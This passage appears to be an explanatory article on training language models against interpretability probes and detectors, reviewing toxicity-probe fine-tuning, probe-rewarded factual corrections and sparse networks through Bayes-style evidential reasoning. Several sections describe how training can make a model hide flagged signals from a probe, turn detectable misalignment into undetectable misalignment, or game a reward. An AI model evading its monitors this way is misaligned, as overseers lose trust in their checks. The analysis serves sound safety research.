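# Training models to be intrinsically interpretable versus training them to satisfy detectors

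## Two training aims and what a good score proves

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, billions of them in a modern language model (a network that continues text). People choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them until the outputs are good. Reading the numbers explains almost nothing about why the finished network gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Most interpretability researchers apply tools to a finished network from outside, but some change the training instead, with one of two aims.

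One aim is to train a network whose structure people can read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most of their weights set to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the most extreme case. A weight of zero means no connection, so anyone tracing what influences what has far fewer paths to follow. The other aim is to train a network to satisfy a detector, which is any trained or prompted scorer that measures a property such as toxicity or falsehood in a model's internal activity or outputs. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small language model with a penalty that increased with the toxicity score a classifier gave its internal activity.

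Either way, the developer ends up with a model that scores well and would like to treat the score as evidence about what goes on inside it. A low toxicity reading is encouraging when the model wasn't trained to produce it, but may be much weaker evidence when it was.

### What there is to read inside a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer in turn computes a new list of activations for each token, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

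Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are easy to confuse, but a network can have either without the other. Weight sparsity means that most of a network's connections are exactly zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that only a few units (neurons, or any other single places in the network where one can read off a number) are active on any one input.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quoted string". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Most neurons in ordinary networks look polysemantic. A leading hypothesis is that superposition causes this: the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

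For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a direction in the plane that the two activations span: (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. Later layers can distinguish the features as long as only one occurs at a time. If the second and third occur together, their sum is (−1, 0), which looks like a negative amount of the first. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. However, the first neuron responds to all three features, so no single label describes it.

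A probe is the most common tool for finding a feature whose location nobody knows. It is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To build a toxicity probe, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text toxic or harmless, and fits a formula that predicts the label. For a linear probe the formula is

$$p_{\text{probe}}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of fitted coefficients, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the network makes any use of it. As Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, point out, the stronger claim needs an intervention: change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

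The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average to see what depends on it. Researchers also use ablation to find circuits, the sets of units and connections said to carry out particular behaviours. They do this by pruning, which searches for the smallest part of a network that still performs a task when the rest is ablated. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an example. A model that writes Python code must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later operation copies that type to the place where the string ends.

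An explanation of this sort can be neat but wrong. It is faithful if it describes the computation that the full model performs. A related failure is leakage, in which information passes through a supposedly readable part of a model in a form that the part's label does not describe. Suppose a model must pass all its information about a film review through one number labelled "how positive is this review?", and the number is 0.7314. The first digit may well represent the sentiment, but the last two could encode the name of the film, which later layers could use.

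Intrinsic interpretability is readability that comes from how a model is built or trained, rather than from tools applied afterwards. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also requires the readable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. The named number for sentiment meets this requirement whether or not there is leakage, but a probe does not, because the model runs just as well without it.

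### Penalty, reward and constraint

To train a network, the developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Software then computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. Each training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A detector or a demand for readability can enter this process in three ways, which put different kinds of pressure on the network.

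**A differentiable penalty.** The developer adds the detector's score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz use

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text and λ sets how heavily toxicity counts. They freeze the probe, so training changes only the language model, but the slopes run through the probe on their way to the model's weights. For the linear probe above, the slope of the score with respect to the activations is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. The probe's own coefficients *w* stand in the formula. Every step therefore includes a push on the activations in exactly the direction that the probe measures.

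Suppose there are just two activations, and the probe uses only the first, with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −2. Harmless text gives activations (0, 0) and a score of 0.12. Toxic text gives (4, 0) and a score of 0.88. Training can lower the second score by making the model stop producing toxic text, or by moving the toxic signal to the other activation, so that toxic text gives (0, 4). In the latter case, the probe gives both kinds of text a score of 0.12, but later layers can tell them apart as easily as before. The penalty favours neither change, so which one happens depends on the rest of the loss and on which is easier for training to reach.

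**A reward.** Here the model writes an output, the detector scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and its basic formula takes three lines to derive. Write π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model with weights θ answers prompt *x* with output *y*, and *R*(*x*, *y*) for the score. The developer wants to raise the average score

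$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The weights appear only in the probabilities, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the thing divided by the thing itself, hence ∇π = π ∇log π, and the sum becomes an average over outputs that the model itself writes:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

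This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the gradient of the log-probability as the direction in weight space that makes an output more likely, and the factor in front of it as a single number for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

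The formula uses the detector's score *R* but not its gradient ∇*R*. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a polite one with probability *p* and a rude one with probability 1 − *p*, and a single weight θ with *p* = σ(θ). The formula then reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*<sub>polite</sub> − *R*<sub>rude</sub>). If the replies are equally likely and the detector gives them 0.9 and 0.2, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The update would be the same if those two scores came from a neural probe, a human rater or a random number generator. In the terms of *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), this kind of estimate needs only sampled values of the score, while a penalty of the kind above needs the score's derivatives. The estimate remains valid when the score jumps abruptly or when the outputs are discrete, as words are, but it tends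 to be noisier.

So a reward doesn't reveal the detector's blind spots in advance. The model must sample an output that exploits one before training can reinforce that output, and in the example the gradient approaches zero as the probability of a reply does. This offers some protection, but a long run samples many outputs and may still find one that exploits a blind spot.

There is a complication when the detector reads the activations of the model in training. The score then depends on the weights in two ways, through what the model writes and through how it represents what it writes. Schulman and colleagues give the full gradient for such cases, and it has two terms:

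$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, R_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + \nabla_\theta R_\theta \,\big]$$

Ordinary policy-gradient training keeps only the first term and treats the score as a fixed number. Adding the second term reintroduces the penalty. Leaving that term out removes the direct push on the activations, but the model can still drift towards texts whose activations the probe misreads. Prasad and colleagues also run their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the score depends only on the text.

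The developer can also constrain the form of the network. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, tightening the limit gradually from a fully connected start. No scorer evaluates the model's behaviour, so a sparse network that writes insults meets the limit as well as one that does not. Every network the procedure produces complies by construction, which leaves no compliance score to raise. Training still minimises the ordinary loss, but the network must now do so with few connections. The hope is that, as a side effect, it will have too few connections to tangle its features, though the rule itself enforces only sparsity.

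The aim of training and the route to it are separate choices. A developer who wants few active units can cap their number (a constraint) or add a smoothed version of that number to the loss (a penalty). With a penalty, readability becomes a score to minimise, much as toxicity was. Work on built-in readability can therefore face the same pressures as detector training, even if it never uses the word "detector".

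### What a pass is worth

Call a model flawed if it has the property that the developer wants to rule out, and sound if it does not. A test has evidential value to the extent that sound models pass it more often than flawed ones do:

$$\text{evidential value} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flawed})}$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that a model is sound by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. If the ratio is 1, passing leaves the odds unchanged.

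Suppose that 10% of the models a developer might train are flawed, and that a detector passes 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. Its evidential value is 9.5. The developer can keep the detector for a final check, or can train against it. Suppose further that training against it truly repairs half of the flawed models and teaches every model, repaired or not, to pass. Out of 1,000 models:

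| | Detector kept for a final check | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 100 | 50 |
| Sound models | 900 | 950 |
| Flawed models that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 950 |
| Evidential value of a pass | 9.5 | 1 |
| Chance that a passing model is flawed | 10 / 865 = 1.2% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |

Training against the detector cut the share of flawed models from 10% to 5%, which helps a developer who must release whatever model comes out first. But a model that passes the detector is now about four times as likely to be flawed as a passing model was before, because the detector no longer separates flawed models from sound ones. A developer who can discard the 135 models in 1,000 that fail the check does better by leaving the detector out of training. To match that result, training would have had to repair about 88 of the 100 flawed models instead of 50.

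However, the developer cannot see the rows that count flawed models. The developer sees only that every model passes, which would happen whether training had repaired all the flawed models or none of them. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a held-out measure, a test that played no part in training or selecting the model and does not closely resemble one that did. If a second detector with the same error rates still worked on the trained models, a pass on it would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.6%. Resemblance matters because a second probe fitted to the same activations with the same labels may well fail on the same models as the first.

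Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses a hypothetical example to argue against training on detectors. Suppose that nine models in ten are misaligned (roughly, they pursue aims their developers did not intend) and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails has weights close to those of an equally misaligned model that passes. If the developer trains new models from different ideas until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer adds the test to the loss, MacDermott expects the chance to be 10%, the same as with no test, because training would probably turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. He acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves, not a theorem. It effectively assumes that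 training against the test never makes a misaligned model aligned.

A later post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, responds to this assumption. Training changes both factors in Bayes' rule, the evidential value of the test and the share of sound models, and their product determines which policy makes a passing model more likely to be sound. If every model passes, the test no longer provides evidence, but training may have improved the models enough to outweigh that loss, particularly if it comes early, before a model is capable enough to fake a pass. Training can also lead to flawed models passing *more* often than sound ones, which makes a pass a reason for suspicion. The post's example is a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes, which a model that never admits any will pass most easily. The algebra is right, but the size of both effects has to be found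 by experiment.

The advice to hold the detector back has its own weakness. It relies on repeated training attempts, and attempts by one research community tend to share their faults. According to the same post, if the first few models fail, that is a reason to think the later ones are bad too. Training runs are also so expensive that there may be only one attempt.

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. MacDermott explains it in terms of probability. Someone who cares about property A notices that A is common among things with property B, and so sets out to produce B. Often, A is then no more common than it is in general. Drawing samples at random until one has B preserves the link between the two properties, but altering a sample until it has B may break it. Some researchers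 worry about this enough to hold that developers should never train on detectors that read a model's internals.

Readability is harder to place in this scheme. "This model looks readable" is also a test that a model can pass, and under a sparsity rule every model passes the part that concerns sparsity. The evidential value of the zeros alone is therefore 1, because they cannot distinguish a sound network from a flawed one. A defender of built-in readability would answer that the zeros are only meant to let a person inspect the network and judge it, and that this inspection played no part in training. That is a good answer if the form imposed by training makes the network readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that it need not, since units in a sparse network may remain polysemantic, and researchers mostly judge success by proxies such as sparsity itself. A network could then have the few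 connections, quiet units or named concepts that people associate with an open mechanism, while using them to carry out the important computation in a way that those features don't reveal. It is therefore an open question whether rewarding a model for readability weakens the evidence in "this model looks readable" in the way that training against a detector weakens a pass.

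## Fine-tuning against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz tested directly whether a probe still works after a developer has trained against it. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model with about a billion weights, in several ways, some with probes and some without. Then they measured how often each resulting model wrote toxic text and how well probes could still detect it. They used the base version, which had not been trained to behave well, because the version tuned as an assistant hardly ever writes anything toxic.

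Every prompt is a request to respond to a toxic comment from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from online discussions. A classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, scores each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. Wehner and Fritz used these classifications as labels to train linear probes, each on 500 replies. The probes take as input the layer 20 activations averaged over all the tokens of a reply. They used layer 20 because toxic and harmless replies were easiest to separate there.

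### A penalty on activations and a ranking of replies

Supervised fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. Wehner and Fritz used 10,000 toxic comments, aiming to let a model learn from unfiltered material without picking up its tone. They added the differentiable penalty described earlier, with λ set to 1. The probe scores the average of the layer-20 activations over each batch of comments.

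The comments in this set-up are fixed, and the ordinary loss still rewards the model for predicting them, including the insults. Training can therefore lower the penalty only by changing how the model represents the same toxic text. Any effect on what the model later writes is indirect.

The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each of 10,000 prompts, the base model wrote five replies. The probe scored all five, and the reply with the lowest score became the preferred one, *y*⁺, and the reply with the highest score the rejected one, *y*⁻. Most of these pairs then went into training with the loss

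$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right]$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before training and β is a constant, here 0.1. The margin *m* is zero at the start and grows as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The slope of −log σ(*m*) is −σ(−*m*), so each step moves the weights in the direction

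$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \big]$$

DPO's gradient looks like the policy gradient with a score of +1 for the preferred reply and −1 for the rejected one, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The gradient doesn't include the probe's formula, so DPO is a mild form of the reward route. The probe only ranks the replies. It reads them once, in the model before fine-tuning (much as Prasad and colleagues read theirs from a frozen copy), and training never produces new replies for it to score. A blind spot in the probe can do harm only if one of the five original replies happened to exploit it.

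Neither method constrains the form of the network.

### What happened to toxicity and detection

Wehner and Fritz measure detection by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes that they had fitted on other data, and two probes that they retrained from scratch on the trained model's activations.

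| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22–23% | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
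| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The paper's tables give no AUC for the base model, so the closest baseline for the penalty is fine-tuning without it. Compared with that baseline, the penalty lowered the single training probe's AUC by about 0.03, while a retrained probe showed no drop. DPO with probes cut toxicity by more than a third and left the training probes almost perfect.

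The toxicity figures are rough because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and tested it on 100 prompts. The toxicity rate was 35% with the penalty and 38% without it, a difference of three replies. The standard error on a difference like that is about seven percentage points, and the same unpenalised training gave 40% in another of their experiments, so there is little reason to believe the penalty changed the model's behaviour. The fall under DPO is more convincing because it is larger and appears in all three versions.

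A probe can also fail without its AUC changing. Suppose toxic replies score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3 before training, and 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. AUC is 1 both times, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 catches every toxic reply before training and none afterwards. Wehner and Fritz believe that training with the penalty had a similar effect, lowering the scores but mostly preserving their order. If so, lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy, but a developer would first have to notice that it was too high.

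A probe's AUC can fall by much more than 0.03. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion weights to give fewer harmful answers. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When they used the same probe only as a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also added a direct penalty on the activations to a run that otherwise trained the model only through its word probabilities. This lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. These were single runs, but the pattern fits the formulas, in which only the penalty pushes activations along the direction that the probe measures. The drop in the toxicity study was probably smaller because the training was mild, since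 the model's behaviour hardly changed either.

### The comparison with a text classifier

Wehner and Fritz also ran DPO using the RoBERTa classifier, and no probes, to choose the pairs. Held-out probes unexpectedly did worse after this than after training with probes (0.866 against 0.938), and retrained probes did much worse (0.770 against 0.926).

They hypothesize that ranking replies by probe score leads the model to keep the features the probe detects, because it uses them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. This is possible, but they did not test it, and the mechanism is less direct than it sounds. In both conditions the model trains only on pairs of texts and never receives a probe score, so the conditions differ only in which replies are labeled preferred and which rejected.

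The result may have more mundane explanations. The models trained with the classifier wrote the fewest toxic replies, and the remaining ones may have been borderline cases that are hard for any probe to classify. If the AUC figures come from the same 100 prompts, they are also based on about 11 toxic replies, so the 0.866 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Fel and colleagues avoided both problems by having every trained model read the same 1,000 held-out answers. They too ran DPO with a scorer that reads only text, and the original probe had an AUC of 0.86 in one model and 0.87 in the other after training, compared with 0.87 before. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that training on text judgements generally damages probes, or that training on probes protects them.

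The lower toxicity rate from classifier-ranked DPO should be discounted similarly, because the same classifier labelled the probes' training data, ranked the DPO pairs and measured toxicity at the end. That version of DPO was therefore trained on the measure used to evaluate it, while the probes were trained to imitate that measure. A held-out measure would have needed a different judge, such as human raters. Text judges also don't always do better than probes. In *probe based data attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, removing or reversing the DPO pairs that a probe ranked as most suspect reduced harmful answers more than using a language model's rankings did.

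### Ten probes instead of one

A natural defence is to train against an ensemble of several probes, in the hope that no single trick will evade them all. In the toxicity study, the average cosine similarity between the ten probes' coefficients is 0.25, where 1 would mean that two probes measure the same direction. However, the probes all read the same layer and were trained on the same classifier's labels, so they share whatever mistakes the classifier makes. The layer also has so many dimensions that many different directions separate the same examples about equally well.

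For DPO, Wehner and Fritz averaged the probabilities from the ten probes. The held-out AUC rose from 0.938 to 0.994, but one more reply in 100 was toxic. For fine-tuning, they compared three ways of combining the probes, and using one at a time, switching on a fixed schedule, worked best. With this method, ten probes gave the same toxicity rate as one and a slightly lower held-out AUC. They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a probe can be retrained afterwards.

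Increasing the penalty weight λ did not help much either. With the fixed schedule, toxicity was 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% as λ rose from 1 to 1,000. One likely reason is that the slope of the probe's score, *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, vanishes as the score approaches zero. Beyond a certain point, a larger λ mostly pushes a tiny score closer to zero, which need not change what the model writes.

The benefit of using several probes may depend on the property they detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a different kind of ensemble, in which the probes learn jointly and each has to catch only some of the bad examples. For harmfulness, the number of probes hardly mattered from 1 to 64. For honesty, however, training against several linear probes raised the model's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to 0.75, while training against one raised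 it only to 0.63.

### What a retrained probe can show

If a retrained probe works, the activations still contain the information in a form that a linear formula can read. After the direct penalty had nearly ruined the original probe, Fel and colleagues fitted a new one that reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, so training had changed how the model encoded harmfulness without removing the information. They treat this as a weaker result than the survival of the original probe, and they rank tests by how much of the original probe the tester may change: nothing, the direction, the kind of formula, the layer, or the model being read. A developer who keeps using the old probe after such training has a broken monitor, even if a new probe would work.

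A retrained probe that works is not evidence that the model behaves well, because its AUC measures how well it separates toxic from harmless replies, not how many replies are toxic. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, some models kept complying with harmful requests even though their scores on the training probe had improved. Fresh linear probes reached AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on two such models, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 on models whose behaviour had improved, and 0.88 and 0.89 before any training. As a test of whether training had repaired the model, the fresh probe therefore had an evidential value of about 1, so it could not have served as the second detector in the earlier example, where 10% of models were flawed.

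A low AUC would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model no longer represents toxicity or that it represents toxicity in a form that a linear probe misses. A model may also need this information to behave well, since it has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it.

A stable probe also doesn't show that the model still uses the information in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a case for the authorship of a text. When developers trained a base model into an assistant, probe results at the text itself changed little, but the model's answers about authorship did change. The researchers could transfer that change between the two versions by copying activations from the positions after the text, where the model prepares its answer. Something similar may apply to toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) attributes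 the fall in toxicity to activation shifts spread across the network's neurons, which is compatible with a model that still represents toxicity and steers its output away from it. Wehner and Fritz concede that they cannot distinguish this from a model that no longer does the toxic processing.

Retraining also needs fresh labelled examples of the behaviour. For toxicity these are easy to get, because the model can write thousands of replies and a classifier can label them from the text alone. But toxic replies become rarer as training succeeds. At a toxicity rate of 11%, collecting 100 toxic replies takes about 900 attempts. For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies, collecting 100 examples would take about a million attempts.

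Deception is harder to label than toxicity because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words, so the right label depends on what the model believed. Researchers often avoid this problem by telling a model to lie, which is how *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* got its honesty labels. On instructed lies like these, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.99. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere, the same kind of probe reached only 0.73, even though the model had not yet been trained against a probe.

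Another way to reduce labelling is to have the trained model read old labelled answers, as Fel and colleagues did. But this tests how the model represents text it reads, while the concern is usually what it does when writing. A developer who could reliably label the trained model's own deceptions would already have a held-out measure of deception, and would need the retrained probe mainly because running it takes fewer resources than labelling.

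## Rewarding factual corrections with probes on a frozen model

Factual errors are easier to label than deception because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what the model believed when it wrote it. A language model may put dozens of names and dates into one biography and invent some of them (known as hallucinating). A second model with web search can check each claim, but this is expensive in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every response. Prasad and colleagues used almost 12 million responses in a single training run.

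They paid for a large set of checks once, trained probes to predict the verdicts from a model's activations, and used the probes' scores as the reward. They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, and that it would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that did the original checking.

### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google assistant with 12 billion weights. The questions came from Longfact++, a collection of about 20,000 prompts in eight fields (such as medicine, law and history) that invite long, detailed answers. Gemma wrote several answers to each. Gemini then extracted the factual claims and looked each one up on the web twice, and the researchers set aside claims on which its two verdicts disagreed. Of almost five million claims, 23% were unsupported, or about 15 in a typical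 answer.

For each unsupported claim, the researchers told Gemma that a grader had flagged it and asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemma maintained 39% of these claims, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. According to Gemini, only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions properly withdrew the claim.

Four probes were trained on these labels. One finds the claims in an answer, another estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. The probes are small networks that can combine information from many tokens and pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. On validation questions, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94.

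In training, Gemma answers a question and the probes flag the claims they consider at least 70% likely to be false. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and a policy-gradient update makes the responses that score above the average for that claim more likely. In outline, the score is a product:

$$R = \text{legible} \times \text{substantive} \times p_{\text{probe}}$$

A copy of the original Gemma, prompted as a judge, sets each of the first two factors to 0 or 1. A correction is substantive if it identifies the error and gives a specific replacement, and a retraction is substantive if it makes clear exactly what it withdraws. A vague apology therefore gets no reward. The actual rule differs from the product in a few cases. For example, illegible responses get −0.2 instead of 0.

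Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model could collect most of the reward by withdrawing everything. To prevent this, the researchers set the reward for a retraction to 0.65 × (*p* − λ), within limits, and adjusted λ at each step:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

where *r̂* is the current share of retractions. If more than 40% of responses are retractions, λ rises and retracting pays less. With λ at 0, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.8 earns 0.52, slightly more than a correction scored at 0.5. With λ at 0.2 it earns only 0.39. The effect is visible in the results. After 60 steps the model properly retracted half of the false claims that the probes had caught and fixed under 3%. By step 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%.

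However, a response that maintains a claim earns no reward, even if the claim is true. Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards, it maintained practically none. This affects only about one claim per answer, but the change results from the reward and does not reflect greater factual knowledge.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

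The model in training, which the researchers call the student, writes the responses. A copy of the original Gemma with fixed weights then processes the student's text. During training, the probes read only this copy's activations, not the student's.

Suppose two versions of the student write the same false sentence about someone's birthplace. In the first, the activations carry a clear sign of doubt that the probe can detect. In the second, training has moved that sign to a place the probe doesn't measure. A probe on the students' own activations might score the sentence 0.2 for the first version and 0.8 for the second, and training would then favour the version with the hidden doubt. A probe on the frozen copy gives both versions 0.2, because the text is the same.

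The second term of the full policy gradient given earlier is therefore zero rather than omitted. If the probes read the student, a change in its activations could still alter the score by accident, and the next update would reinforce whatever the student had just written. Freezing the copy that the probes read rules out this accidental route as well as the direct one.

The student can still raise its score by writing text that the frozen copy misreads. As with any reward, it must first happen to write such text, but Steven Byrnes points out in a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that it could get there in small steps if partly misleading text earns a partial reward. Prasad and colleagues add some protection with the judges and a penalty for moving far from a recent version of the model, both of which discourage strange text.

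The frozen copy also gets some facts wrong. If the original Gemma has high confidence in a wrong date, a "correction" that introduces that date may well score highly. Because the probes were trained on web-checked labels, they can correct for some of Gemma's overconfidence, but only where its activations show some sign of it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's internal signals being well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its claims are true.

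Freezing the copy that the probes read also doesn't keep the student's own activations stable. They may drift as the student learns to write differently, and the reward neither encourages nor prevents this. Prasad and colleagues conclude that models change their behaviour far more easily than their representations. This claim is somewhat stronger than the experiment can support, because changing its representations would not have raised the student's reward. The experiment did test whether learning to correct errors is easier than learning to write text that fools the frozen copy, and those results are encouraging.

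### What makes up the 58%

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions, is for a whole system. Probes monitor the trained model as it writes and flag claims. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses, the reward probes help choose one, and that response goes into the answer before the model continues.

The table gives averages per answer, calculated from the three training runs the researchers report. The last column gives the chance that a claim is unsupported if the probes did not flag it.

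| | Unsupported claims | Flagged | Missed | Unflagged claim is unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing inserted | 17.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 13% |
| Original model, responses inserted | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 12% |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 9.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 8% |

The trained model alone makes 15.8 unsupported claims instead of 17.5, which accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Inserting the responses lowers the number to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points. Prasad and colleagues suggest that an early correction stops the model from building on the mistake and may also make it more careful in general. The remaining 13 points come directly from the responses, which properly address about 3.1 false claims per answer but alter about 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 2.2.

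Much of the 35-point effect doesn't need the training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the original model's own responses already produces a 24.9% reduction. With the direct effect included, the original model in the same system reaches a reduction of about 31%. The fairest measure of what reinforcement learning added is therefore the difference between 31% and 58%. This is still a large improvement, with the trained system leaving about 7.4 unsupported claims per answer, compared with about 12 for the untrained system.

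The model achieved this while making nearly as many claims as before. It made 63.4 claims per answer on its own and 59.1 with responses inserted, compared with 63.6 before training. Its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. In 1,000 blind comparisons of answers without insertions, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so the evaluation isn't strictly held out. If Gemini systematically labels a certain kind of true claim as false, the probes may have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation would reward it. The toxicity study had this problem with its text classifier. The problem is less serious here because Gemini checks claims against the web and the researchers audited its labels by hand.

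### Whether the probes still work on the trained model

At test time, the probes read the trained model directly instead of a frozen copy. With nothing inserted, they caught 61% of its unsupported claims, compared with 62% for the original model. The researchers used a threshold of 0.7 throughout, which makes this a stricter test than AUC, which would not reflect a general fall in the scores.

The number of errors that the probes miss fell from 6.6 to 6.2 per answer. It should have risen if the model had learned to make its false claims in a form that the probes don't detect. The number of errors that the probes do detect fell about twice as fast in percentage terms, as expected, since the probes determine which errors the model is trained on.

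With responses inserted, the share of errors that the probes caught fell from 62% in the original model to 56% in the trained one. The remaining errors may be the ones the model is most confident about, which would be hard for any probe to catch. The activations may also have drifted. Retraining the probes would help distinguish these explanations.

We can treat a claim as passing if the probes don't flag it. The evidential value of a pass was about 2.6 for the original model with nothing inserted, and about 2.2 for the trained model with responses inserted. But the share of unsupported claims fell from 28% to 16%, which more than made up for the loss, so an unflagged claim became more trustworthy. Defenders of training on a detector hope for this kind of trade-off. It could be measured here because Gemini could look up the claims that the probes had missed.

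Prasad and colleagues also tested the two probes that had supplied the training reward. They had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose among them, reading either the original model or the trained one. Either way, the chosen response dealt properly with about 55% of the correctly flagged claims. Damage to the probes would be hard to detect from this result, though, because a single response with no selection already succeeded about 52% of the time. Selection had a clearer effect on outright fixes, which rose from about 17% to 23%, again regardless of which model the probes read.

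### The most forbidden technique

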